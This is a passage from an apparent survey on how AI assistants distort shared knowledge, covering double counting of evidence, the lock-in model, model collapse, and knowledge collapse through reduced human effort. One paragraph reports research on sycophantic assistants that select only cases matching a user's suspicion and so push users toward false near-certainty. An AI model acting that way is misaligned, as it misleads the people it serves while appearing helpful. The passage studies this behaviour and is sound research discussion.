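Doctor B's first update, from 10% to 25%, is correct, because A's patients are new evidence for B. Doctor A's first update is a mistake, because the AI has only told her about her own patients. After three rounds both doctors are almost certain, though there has been only one run of births and the right answer is still 25%.

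In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people hold beliefs without any measure of confidence, so feedback can only change whose signals count most. When people also track how sure they are, feedback can make them surer without new evidence.

### Persuasion bias and naive herding

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call people's failure to allow for repetition in what they hear *persuasion bias*. They show that a person's influence then depends on connections as well as accuracy. This is why one of the three doctors in the last section had so much influence. Both colleagues kept repeating her own estimate back to her.

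Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, apply a similar mistake to people who decide one after another. Each person states a belief that fully reveals what they think, which would lead rational people to the truth. But Eyster and Rabin's people assume that everyone before them relied only on a private signal. The second person's belief combines two signals, so the third person, who adds the first two beliefs together, counts the first signal twice. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. (The paper's general formula gives double these figures, apparently by a slip, since its own examples match the ones here.)

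From the second person onwards, the first signal has half the total weight in each person's belief. In a long line, the second has a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The squares of these weights add up to about a third, so the tenth person's belief and the thousandth person's are each roughly as reliable as three equally weighted signals. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, 11% of lines ended up fully confident of the wrong answer. Rational herds can't be this confident and wrong so often, because rational people who are 99% sure are right 99% of the time.

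So stating probabilities instead of yes or no isn't enough to protect naive people, though it protects rational people from cascades. A steady supply of private evidence isn't enough either. Eyster and Rabin also consider three people who take turns forever and get a new signal each time. Each would learn the truth alone, but together they may settle on the wrong answer.

This mistake is easier to make when people share an AI. Suppose 20 people endorse a news story after seeing the same verdict from an AI that is right 85% of the time. If all of them just followed the AI, their endorsements provide no more evidence than that one verdict, which puts the odds that the story is true at about 6 to 1. An observer who treats them as 20 independent judgments, each right 70% of the time, would put the odds at about 23 million to 1. Lu and colleagues prove that this false confidence grows without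 limit as the number of people increases.

### Experiments on correlation neglect

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people make this mistake even when they know where their information comes from. Participants guessed how many items an imaginary container held, using estimates from four equally reliable computers. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one of the others. The experimenters explained this, so participants could calculate the original four estimates.

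In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because A's estimate of 12 gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The true number was 10, so the extra weight on A's estimate reduced the error in this round. Over many rounds, it would make the error variance 75% larger.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0 (fully corrected for the repetition) to 1 (ignored it). The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the averages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate estimates. Tripling the rewards barely changed this. When Enke and Zimmermann sorted participants into two types, about 17% corrected almost perfectly and the rest ignored most of the repetition.

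However, the median fell to zero in a simpler version of the task, and pointing out the repetition also helped a lot. Most participants could do the arithmetic but didn't see that they needed to. In a 2013 version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann found the same neglect when people forecast German economic growth from two newspaper articles with overlapping sources. Repetition is even harder to correct for in an assistant's answer, since users are rarely told whose evidence went into it.

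### Overlap within one conversation

Counting evidence twice in a single consultation does little harm to decisions. Suppose a doctor relies on three equally informative pieces of evidence and is right 70% of the time. She then hears the opinion of an AI that has only one of the three pieces, and treats that opinion as independent evidence. In the model from *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), her accuracy falls to 69%, because one piece now has twice the weight of the others. If the AI had all three pieces, her accuracy would stay at 70%, but she would think she had twice as much evidence as she does.

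Kong and colleagues show that a slightly informed AI can be worse than no AI for someone who already has more than half of its evidence, trusts it fully and ignores the overlap. Distrust reduces the harm, and in the data they analysed, people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

Repeated questions can do more damage if the assistant is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with its user. Suppose doctor A, who is at 25%, asks an assistant for other doctors' experience. The assistant has many cases on both sides to draw on but picks three that fit her suspicion. Each is genuine and as informative as her own, so she moves to 90%. A doctor whose own run of births was reassuring would start at 4%, get three more reassuring runs, and end at 0.1%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that this can happen to unbiased doctors if they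 are unaware that their own view determined which cases they saw. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a model to show that a user whose only mistake is to think the chatbot impartial can still become almost certain of something false.

### The lock-in model

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask when double counting grows until a whole population can no longer learn. In their model, people estimate a quantity and each takes a new, independent measurement every round. The precision of a person's own evidence, p, therefore grows by the same amount each round. People also hear one another's overall beliefs, along with how precise those beliefs are supposed to be, q. They add this claimed precision to their own:

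q(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + W q(t)

W is the *trust matrix*. Its entry wᵢⱼ is the share of person j's claimed precision that person i accepts, so 1 means accepting all of it and 0.1 means accepting a tenth. People then average their own evidence with what they hear, weighting each by its precision.

The outcome depends on the *spectral radius* of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. After many rounds of passing evidence around, each further round multiplies that evidence by about this factor. If the spectral radius is below 1, repeated evidence fades and everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is above 1, claimed precision grows exponentially while first-hand evidence grows only steadily, so new measurements soon count for almost nothing and beliefs stop changing.

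The theorem as printed contains an error. It states that above the threshold, a person's *private* average, the mean of their own measurements, has zero probability of converging on the truth. But that average doesn't depend on anyone else, so by the law of large numbers it always converges. The proof concerns a person's overall belief, which includes what they hear from others, and the claim makes sense only for that belief.

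Now let one AI exchange beliefs with N − 1 users who don't talk to each other. The AI accepts a share λ₁ of each user's claimed precision, and each user accepts a share λ₂ of the AI's. Evidence that goes from the users to the AI and back is multiplied by λ₁, added up over N − 1 users, and multiplied by λ₂. Beliefs therefore freeze if

(N − 1) λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, N is 101, and trust of 0.1 in each direction means each round trip multiplies old evidence by exactly 1. If trust is 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and ten trips multiply the evidence by 6.7. If trust is 0.09, the factor is 0.81, and ten trips shrink the evidence to about an eighth. Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would meet it.

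### How wrong the frozen belief is

Qiu and colleagues describe lock-in to a false belief as inevitable above the threshold, but they count any belief that isn't exactly right as false. The size of the error depends on how quickly beliefs freeze. With 100 users and trust of 0.11, each round trip's measurements end up with 1/1.21 of the weight of the previous round trip's. With these shrinking weights, the frozen belief is as accurate as a plain average of about 21 measurements from each user, or 2,100 in all. If a single measurement has an error of 10 points, the frozen belief is typically off by only 0.2 points.

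Someone working alone would need 2,100 measurements to be that accurate. They would keep improving after that, though, while the AI's users would not. With full trust in both directions, beliefs would rest almost entirely on the first round or two of measurements and be off by 0.7 to 1 point.

These errors are small because the model's measurements are independent and unbiased. If the first hundred doctors had all used the same faulty test, its error would become permanent too. If the manufacturer later changed the drug, what doctors saw in their own patients could no longer change their minds. So the main danger in the model is that people become unable to correct their beliefs, even if their first beliefs are nearly right.

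### Adding up confidence or averaging it

The threshold is so easy to reach in a large population because the AI adds up its users' confidence. Suppose it averages their claimed precision instead. Its trust in each user is then 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes

(N − 1) × 1/(N − 1) × λ₂ = λ₂ > 1

The number of users drops out. Beliefs freeze only if users inflate the AI's claims, which means trusting it more than their own evidence.

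Adding up pieces of evidence is correct when they are independent, but a language model trained on doctors' notes may behave more as if it averaged them. If every note calls a drug *probably* safe, the model will most likely learn to call it probably safe. But an assistant that reports that a hundred doctors agree invites its user to add up their judgments.

Averaging avoids lock-in but can waste evidence. If 100 users have one measurement each and count half of an averaging AI's claimed precision, their final beliefs are only as accurate as about four measurements. If the AI adds instead, and it and the users each count 0.099 of the other's claimed precision, the final beliefs are as accurate as about 96 measurements. Repeated passes make up for how little each side counts the other's evidence at first. Mild double counting can help people who trust one another too little, but a slight increase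 in trust would push this group over the threshold for lock-in.

The model also assumes that nobody notices when the AI claims more evidence than all its users could have gathered. If users capped its claims at that amount, the explosive growth would stop and their own measurements would keep a small but steady influence. Qiu and colleagues mention other forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI capabilities that don't come from human data, but leave open how strong these are.

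### Evidence from simulated and real users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model from 2025. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. They repeatedly consulted an "authority" that ran on the same model and got its views from the agents. On all four topics, the agents' opinions started out varied and ended up clustered near one end of the scale.

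This shows that such a loop can remove disagreement, but the instructions probably contributed. They described the authority as an expert and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance in under ten words. They also required the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, which tends to eliminate the others over time even if nobody double counts evidence. The agents received no private evidence and most of the topics had no clear right answer, so the simulation couldn't test whether the group had stopped learning.

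Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, variety was lower after version changes on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two.

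Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at some tasks and so attract different questions. The study also measures what people wrote about, which may have little to do with how confident they were or whether they had counted any evidence twice.

The models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Later experiments on related questions have had mixed results. Hashemi and colleagues cite one in which groups of AIs revising stories lost variety, while groups of people and AIs kept more of it. They cite another with preliminary signs that networks of people and AIs end up less polarised.

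### Returning only what is new

The same problem occurs in sensor networks, where engineers call it *data incest*. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) explains that it arises when information can reach the same place by two paths. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) simulates a company in which a senior manager's opinion passes through the staff and comes back in their reports. An algorithm that removed the repeats cut the mean squared error of the manager's final estimate from 0.31 to 0.14.

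An AI could do something similar by telling each user only what that user did not supply. In the two-doctor example, it would tell doctor B about A's patients and tell doctor A that it had nothing to add. Both would be at 25% and stay there.

To avoid counting evidence twice, the AI has to leave out each user's own latest report and subtract from each report whatever it had told that person before. The first step alone is not enough, because by the second round B's belief contains A's evidence, and the AI would pass it back to A as B's. With 100 users, that step reduces the growth factor only from 100λ₁λ₂ to 99λ₁λ₂. The subtraction gives the AI a record of each user's first-hand evidence, so it can send everyone the sum of the others'. If users accept this sum at face value, the threshold disappears for any number of users. They all reach the efficient benchmark, and further rounds change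 nothing until someone takes a new measurement.

This works if the AI is the only link between its users. If doctor A tells doctor B about her patients over lunch and B mentions them to the AI, the AI will present them to A as new evidence unless B says where they came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trains language models to distinguish relayed evidence from new evidence, and this reduced amplification in a simulated feedback loop. Kong and colleagues suggest training an AI to supply what its user lacks, which can improve the user's decisions even if the AI becomes no more accurate.

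Telling a model to count each source once can backfire. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four current models three reports from each of two sources. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, and one if they are copies. At the two levels tested in between, where the errors are partly related, they are worth 1.7 and 1.3.

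When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which made their answers worse because they threw away good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case, but it did better when the reports were copies. Shao and colleagues told the models how closely the reports were related, but three notes from the same hospital ward seldom come with that information, and they may describe three births or one.

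## Retraining on AI-assisted text and the loss of rare knowledge

Double counting gives some evidence too much weight. Retraining can also remove evidence, because an observation that only a few people wrote down may be missing from the model output used to train the next model. How serious this kind of model collapse will be depends mostly on how many new observations keep entering the training data.

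### Why copying adds no information

Suppose obstetricians publish 1,000 case reports and a developer trains a model on them. The model writes 1,000 new reports, and a second model trains on those. The births can affect the new reports only through the original ones, so anyone who already has the originals can learn nothing more about the drug from the copies. This is an example of the *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory:

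information in the model's output about the state ≤ information in its training text about the state

Model output can still be useful despite the inequality. It might reveal that two reports from different continents describe the same malformation, which the reports implied but no reader had noticed. Processing can add information if it includes a check against the world, such as an experiment or a review by someone who has seen other patients. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, observes that every effective remedy for model collapse brings in something from outside the loop, such as fresh human data, the original data, or a verifier.

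### Why rare content disappears first

The inequality says that copying can't add information, but not that it must lose any. Losses occur partly because each model learns from a limited sample. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare side effect, and the next model trains on 1,000 texts drawn at random from that distribution. The chance that none of them mentions it is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

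If each new model reproduces the frequencies in its sample perfectly and then supplies the next sample, the losses accumulate:

| Texts that mention the fact, out of 1,000 | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 5 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

A lost fact can't come back unless someone outside the loop reports it again. How often the surviving facts appear also becomes misleading. Across many facts that each start in one text in 1,000, the average frequency stays the same, so the 16% that survive ten rounds each appear in about six texts in 1,000. Most rare side effects, for example, would disappear, and a few would be mentioned unusually often.

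Quantities lose their extremes in a similar way. Suppose a model fits a bell curve to 100 measurements, draws 100 new values from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on. The fitted centre is always in the middle of its own sample, so the values look slightly less spread out than they should. The standard maximum-likelihood fit keeps on average 99/100 of the variance each round, and after 100 rounds it keeps

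0.99^100 ≈ 37%

A typical run keeps only about 13%, which is below the average because the curve happens to stay wide in a few runs. The centre also shifts, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error in real models besides sampling: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit even if the model can represent it. Faster retraining, which also shifts influence between groups in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, means more rounds of these errors each year.

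### Replacing old data or keeping it

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained successive generations of a small language model, OPT-125m, each on text generated by the one before. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) reproduces one of their examples, which starts from a passage about medieval church towers. The original model continued the passage with muddled architectural history. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues distinguished an early stage of collapse, when the models lose rare content, from a late stage, when their output is narrow and barely resembles the original data.

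Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this result depended on throwing away the old data. If developers keep the original text and add each model's output to it, the error stays bounded. The average of a set of measurements shows why. Say the first average has error variance v, and each round adds a batch of model output as large as the original data. If the new batch replaces the old one, each round adds up to v to the variance. If the developer keeps everything, the t-th batch makes up only 1/t of the pool, so its sampling error adds at most v/t². The total can't exceed

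v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64v

In the bell-curve example, the error in the centre grows from 0.1 to 0.8 standard deviations over 100 rounds when new data replace old, but never exceeds about 0.13 when all the data are kept. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result for linear regression by proving that the error almost surely grows without limit when data are replaced and almost surely stays bounded when they accumulate.

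Developers can store old text cheaply, so it is unrealistic to assume that new text replaces it in training. But an archive preserves only what people had written by the time it closed. A model trained only on medical journals published up to 1960 would not learn that thalidomide causes birth defects, which doctors first reported in 1961.

### Mixtures of human and AI text

Developers who collect text from the web get new human writing mixed with AI output and can't reliably tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for bell curves. Each round adds a batch of data to the pool, some real and some from the current model, and the next model treats all the data alike. They prove that the model still converges on the true curve if any fixed share of each batch is real, however small. The share can even shrink towards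 zero if it does so slowly enough.

Convergence may take impractically long, though. The estimated centre improves at the normal rate as long as AI output makes up less than half of each batch, and much more slowly after that:

| AI share of each new batch | Growth in data needed to halve the mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10^15 times |

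Detecting AI text is therefore much more useful when most of the text is AI-generated. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that with a million samples, 90–95% of them AI output, a perfect detector would make the data about 1,000 times as informative. They also trained an image generator on mixtures of real and AI-generated images. It improved whenever some images were real, but when the AI share was large it eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict.

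In the bell-curve model, AI output differs from its training data mainly by chance. Real models may also add a consistent slant. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found that websites with AI text scored about twice as high on a measure of positive tone as other websites, though AI may simply write more of the pages that are cheerful anyway, such as advertising. Suppose each model shifts its output by an amount b relative to its training text, and a share α of that text comes from earlier models with the same slant. The output's total shift, d, then settles where

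d = αd + b, which gives d = b / (1 − α)

With half AI text the shift is 2b, and with 90% it is 10b. Collecting more of the same mixture doesn't reduce it.

Researchers still disagree about whether mixing human and AI data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one proof that collapse persists when developers mix the two, and an argument that accumulating data, rather than replacing old data with new AI output, only delays it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation works only under certain regularity conditions. Part of the dispute is about whether "collapse" means that errors grow without limit or that a model does worse than one trained on human text alone. A steady supply of human text usually prevents the first, but almost any mixture with flawed AI output will lead to the second.

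### What filters remove

Le trained a series of simple language models, starting with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each new model trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from its predecessor's output and, in some conditions, from the book. To test directly for the loss of rare knowledge, Le counted how many of the rare words in the first training text remained after 12 rounds.

| Training text in each round | Rare words kept |
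|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% |
| 10% new human text | 49% |
| 30% new human text | 75% |
| 50% new human text | 86% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% |
| Model output filtered for resemblance to human text | 2% |

A calculation based only on random sampling, like the one for the rare side effect, predicted the results for the unfiltered mixtures to within three percentage points. New human text is more valuable than its share suggests because each model also passes on some of the rare words that earlier batches supplied. On its own, the 10% of new human text would have supplied only 15% of the rare words.

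The filter made things worse because text that closely resembles typical human writing contains few rare words. Keeping a random half of the output did no harm. A filter that favoured rare words kept 56% of them, but the models became worse at predicting human text, presumably because odd words are often mistakes. A filter must distinguish rare truths from rare errors, and plausibility is a poor guide. For example, a model trained on the medical journals available in 1961 would probably have rated McBride's letter about thalidomide as rather implausible.

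Larger pretrained models may lose rare words more slowly. When Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m on Wikipedia text, 59% of the rare words remained after ten rounds of training on model output alone, more than the 33% predicted from sampling. Every round started from the same pretrained model, which had probably already learned many of these words and could produce them again.

### Facts that go out of date

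A perfect copy can still be wrong if the world has changed. In Le's model, new human text covers a share φ of facts each round, and a share u of facts change. If the model copies everything else perfectly, the share it gets right settles at

φ / [1 − (1 − φ)(1 − u)]

For example, if new text covers 10% of facts and 5% change each round, the model ends up correct on 69% of them. It gives outdated answers on the other 31%, so the user doesn't see a missing answer that would signal a problem. Le found the same pattern in language models trained on 2,000 fictional facts. Models that built on their predecessor's weights remembered more when the facts stayed fixed, but repeated more outdated answers when the facts changed.

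### The same loop through web search

An assistant that searches the web can read its own past answers without any retraining. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse* with questions such as who the best Twitch streamers are. A model answered from a set of web pages, turned one or more of its answers into articles, and then answered again with those articles among its sources. In 80% of 1,528 simulations, it ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This didn't happen when the model's own articles were left out of its sources.

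One such article was sometimes enough, because the models cited their own articles more often than other pages of similar quality. But the simulations added no new human-written pages, and most of the questions had no single right answer. The experiment therefore shows how quickly variety can disappear, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost along with it.

### New observations in AI-assisted text

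Most of these studies divide text into human and AI output, but for private knowledge it matters more whether the text adds new information. A doctor might dictate the details of two malformed births and let an assistant write the report, which then contains a new private signal even though an AI wrote it. Another doctor might ask the assistant about the drug and then type, without help, that it seems safe, which adds nothing new. The data-processing inequality applies fully only to the second doctor's text, because the first doctor's report includes information from patients that didn't come through the AI.

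Suppose a developer collects 1,000 notes about the drug, of which AI drafted 400 and doctors typed 600. A quarter of each group, 100 AI-drafted notes and 150 typed ones, describe a case the doctor saw. Removing every AI-drafted note would discard 40% of the cases without raising the share of notes that describe one. The developer would also keep 450 typed notes that describe no case, some of which may only repeat an assistant's answer. A record of where each claim came from would be more useful here than a record of who typed it.

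AI-assisted text can also contain some new information. The doctors described earlier gave an assistant's estimate 80% of the weight and their own patients' results 20%. If they see new patients every round, and each new assistant learns the average of their latest reports, the assistant's error shrinks to 80% of its previous size each round. After ten rounds, about 11% of the original error remains (apart from sampling error), even though the AI influenced every report. This process can correct an average that every doctor has evidence about, but it does little to preserve knowledge of a side effect that only one doctor has seen if that doctor defers to the assistant and leaves it out.

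### How much web text AI writes

The best current estimates are that AI writes or substantially edits a third to a half of new web text. Dolezal and colleagues put the share at 35% of newly published English-language websites by mid-2025, up from almost nothing in late 2022. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also found 35% among English pages published since ChatGPT's release, in a sample from July 2026. However, the researchers could date only 10–15% of pages, and these may not be typical. The marketing firm Graphite estimates that AI has been the main author of about half of new articles, blog posts and listicles for more than a year (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026).

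All of these figures rely on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text. Dolezal and colleagues' detector made no mistakes on test passages of more than 50 words, but the tests were small and used older models. Pew's detector wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT and agreed with a commercial version on 96% of pages. For an earlier Graphite study, To Vima, a Greek newspaper, gives error rates of 4.2% for human text and 0.6% for AI text. If a detector's error rates are known, a simple correction is

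true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the Graphite rates, a measured 50% would become 48%.

Estimates for the whole web, including old pages, vary more. Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on 10% of English pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same open detector and web archive, added a second detector for English, and corrected for errors. They estimate 33% for English-only pages and 24% for all languages in August 2026. In their tests, the shared detector missed about 27% of fully AI-generated English texts and 64% of AI texts in other languages. Correcting the 10% estimate for a 27% miss rate raises it only to about 13%, so missed text doesn't explain most of the gap. The two groups also chose their pages and set the detector's cutoff differently.

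Training data may contain less AI text than these figures suggest. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 12% of pages from the most-linked sites, compared with 28% from the least-linked, and on only about 6% of pages with .gov or .edu addresses. Developers who favour well-known sources would avoid much of this text, but they would also miss many of the small sites where local knowledge is most likely to appear.

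*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that languages with little online text could be harmed first, because easily produced AI text may soon exceed the human text in them. So far, Visokay and colleagues have found less AI text on non-English pages (17%) than on English ones, but they group all non-English languages together, so a small language could still be an exception.

So far there is little sign that the web has become less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning, on their measure, but found no significant rise in factual errors as AI text became more common. Rare knowledge could disappear without changing that error rate, since a page can omit a side effect and still contain no errors.

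### When an AI chooses for its users

In recommendation systems, the retraining loop affects users' private knowledge of what they would choose for themselves. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, model a platform that retrains on both users' own choices and choices they left to an AI. They prove that recommendations become more concentrated with each round, and conclude that long-run diversity depends on the share of preference data that comes from users themselves.

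The size of the effect follows from their assumptions. Suppose 100 songs are equally popular, and variety is one divided by the chance that two recommendations are the same. Perfect variety would then be 100.

| Users' own choices per round | AI's choices per round | Long-run variety |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 91 |
| 500 | 500 | 88 |
| 100 | 900 | 66 |
| 10 | 990 | 17 |
| 10 | 90 | 17 |

The last two rows have different shares of user data but the same variety, so the number of genuine choices matters as well as their share. A popular service could let AI make most choices and still learn what its users like in general. It would have more trouble learning unusual tastes, because few genuine choices reflect them.

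### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson asks whether people will look for knowledge that is missing from a language model's training data, which the language model can't decide to do itself. In Peterson's model, knowledge is a distribution, with common ideas in the centre and unusual ones in the tails. People can sample from the whole distribution, or more easily get AI answers that come mostly from the centre. What they find adds to public knowledge, and each generation judges what is worth looking for by what the previous one preserved.

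If AI answers are 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount. Peterson measures that gap with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 with no discount, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount. Peterson calls this narrowing *knowledge collapse*, though other researchers use the term for the more drastic case in which people gather so little information that shared knowledge disappears.

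These numbers come from a simulation with chosen settings and aren't a forecast. The result also depends on AI answers staying near the centre. An assistant that finds an obscure case report makes the tails easier to reach, which should help in this model. People can also prevent the collapse if they know how valuable the tails are and seek them out. But a doctor who has seen only the assistant's usual answers may have little reason to think anything is missing.

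## Why people may stop gathering knowledge

In most of the models so far, people get private signals without effort. Doctors already have patients, for example, and the models cover only what happens to the evidence. (Peterson's simulation, in which people choose between easy AI answers and a wider search, is an exception.) In practice, someone has to run the trial, write up the case or spend an evening tracing a software fault. People who can get a good answer without this work may stop doing it.

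### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out a contradiction in the idea of a perfectly informative market. If a share's price already reflected everything anyone could find out about a company, an investor who researched the company would do no better than one who only looked at the price. Nobody would then pay for research, so the price would have no findings to reflect. But if nobody did research, the first investor to do some could profit from it.

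In their solution, prices also move for reasons unrelated to the research, for instance because some investors need cash. This noise hides part of what informed investors know, so they can earn enough to cover the cost of their research. Suppose research costs each investor $1,000 a year, and informed investors together make $50,000 a year from trading with uninformed ones. About 50 investors will then do research. If ten of them stop, the other 40 make $1,250 each, which attracts others to start.

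An AI that pooled everyone's evidence and gave it away would reduce the reward for research in the same way. An obstetrician who can read the combined conclusions of the whole profession gains little from following up a few more patients. In the market example, the problem corrects itself because research pays better when fewer people do it. With shared knowledge, the opposite can also happen, so that people gain less from learning when others know less.

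### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model this second possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). This model differs from Acemoglu's earlier one, in which an AI averages people's beliefs. They assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works and which drugs treat it. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. In their main model, context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

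Each generation inherits a shared stock of general knowledge. Its members then choose how hard to work on their own cases, receive an AI's advice on them, and decide what to do. Working on a case produces both knowledge of that case and general knowledge. For example, a doctor who works out why one patient reacted badly to a drug learns about the patient and also a little about the drug.

A doctor who investigates a patient's case helps that patient and adds to what other doctors know, but is rewarded only for helping the patient. In a large community, one doctor's contribution to shared knowledge makes no noticeable difference to that doctor, and later doctors benefit without giving anything in return. People therefore do less of this work than would be best for society, even without AI.

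The stock, X, is the precision of the community's shared estimate. It changes as follows:

1 / X(t + 1) = 1 / [X(t) + λIe(t)] + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is the general knowledge gained from a unit of effort. Σ² measures how much the world changes between generations, for example because new diseases appear. If the stock is 4 and people add 6, the variance of the shared estimate falls to 1/10. If changes in the world then add 0.1 to the variance, the next generation inherits a stock of 1/0.2 = 5. If people had added nothing, it would have inherited about 2.9.

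AI advice replaces effort because the more precisely people already know their own case, the less they gain by working to learn more. The precision of a person's knowledge about their own case is the sum of what they knew beforehand, what they learned by working, and what the AI told them. If an estimate counts as right when it falls within one unit of the truth, it is right 68% of the time with a precision of 1, 84% with 2, 95% with 4, and 97% with 5. Work that adds 1 to precision therefore raises the chance of being right by 16 percentage points for someone who starts at 1, but by only 2 points for someone whom the AI has already brought to 4.

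Shared knowledge gives people more reason to gather their own. For example, understanding a patient's case helps only if the doctor's general knowledge of the disease is also right, so the expected benefit of studying the case is proportional to the chance that the general knowledge is right. A doctor therefore has more reason to examine a patient carefully when the profession understands the disease.

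### The elasticity threshold

Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward falls. In the model, effort e costs e^α/α, where α is above 1. People work until one more unit of effort costs as much as it brings in, which gives

effort = (reward for an extra unit)^ε, where ε = 1/(α − 1)

The exponent ε is the *elasticity* of effort. If ε is 4, a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by 34%. A cost exponent of α = 1.2 gives an elasticity of 5, so the same fall reduces effort by 41%.

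Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the critical elasticity is 4. If a community has lost nearly all its general knowledge and its stock falls by another factor of 100, the reward for effort falls by a factor of 10, because the chance that the general part is right is proportional to the square root of the stock when the stock is this small. The effort needed to maintain the stock falls by a factor of 10,000. It is proportional to the square of the stock, because a very vague estimate loses little when the world changes. Actual effort falls by a factor of 10 raised to the power of the elasticity. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls by a factor of 1,000, so people still do more than enough to maintain the stock and it recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls by a factor of 100,000, so they do too little and the stock keeps shrinking.

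Below an elasticity of 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge therefore ends up at the same long-run level. More accurate AI lowers that level but can't create a trap in which the stock of knowledge shrinks to zero. Above 4, the community ends up with either a large stock or none, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and reduces the large stock. At some critical accuracy the two meet, and beyond it the stock shrinks towards zero however large it was at the start.

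The threshold of 4 depends on the details of the model. If the reward near zero were proportional to the stock itself rather than to its square root, the threshold would be 2. In one of the paper's extensions, the general knowledge people produce is proportional to effort raised to a power β, and the threshold becomes 4/β.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the result depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. They expect it to vary widely, since licensing, liability and professional pride also lead doctors and engineers to work carefully. Economists usually find that working hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1. But hours may be a poor guide to how hard people think about a problem when an AI has already given them a good answer.

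### When more accurate advice does harm

A numerical example shows how AI can help at first and then do harm. In the example, 1,000 people pool what they learn, with an elasticity of 5. A decision is worth 1 if both parts are right and 0 otherwise. Before making any effort, each person knows their own case with a precision of 1. Each unit of effort adds 10 to that precision and 1 to the shared stock, and changes in the world add 0.1 to the variance each generation. The table gives the long-run outcome for a community that starts with a large stock.

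| AI's precision | Effort compared with no AI | General part right | Context part right | Value of a decision minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.8% | 89% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 49% | 99.7% | 90% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 12% | 99.3% | 93% | 0.91 |
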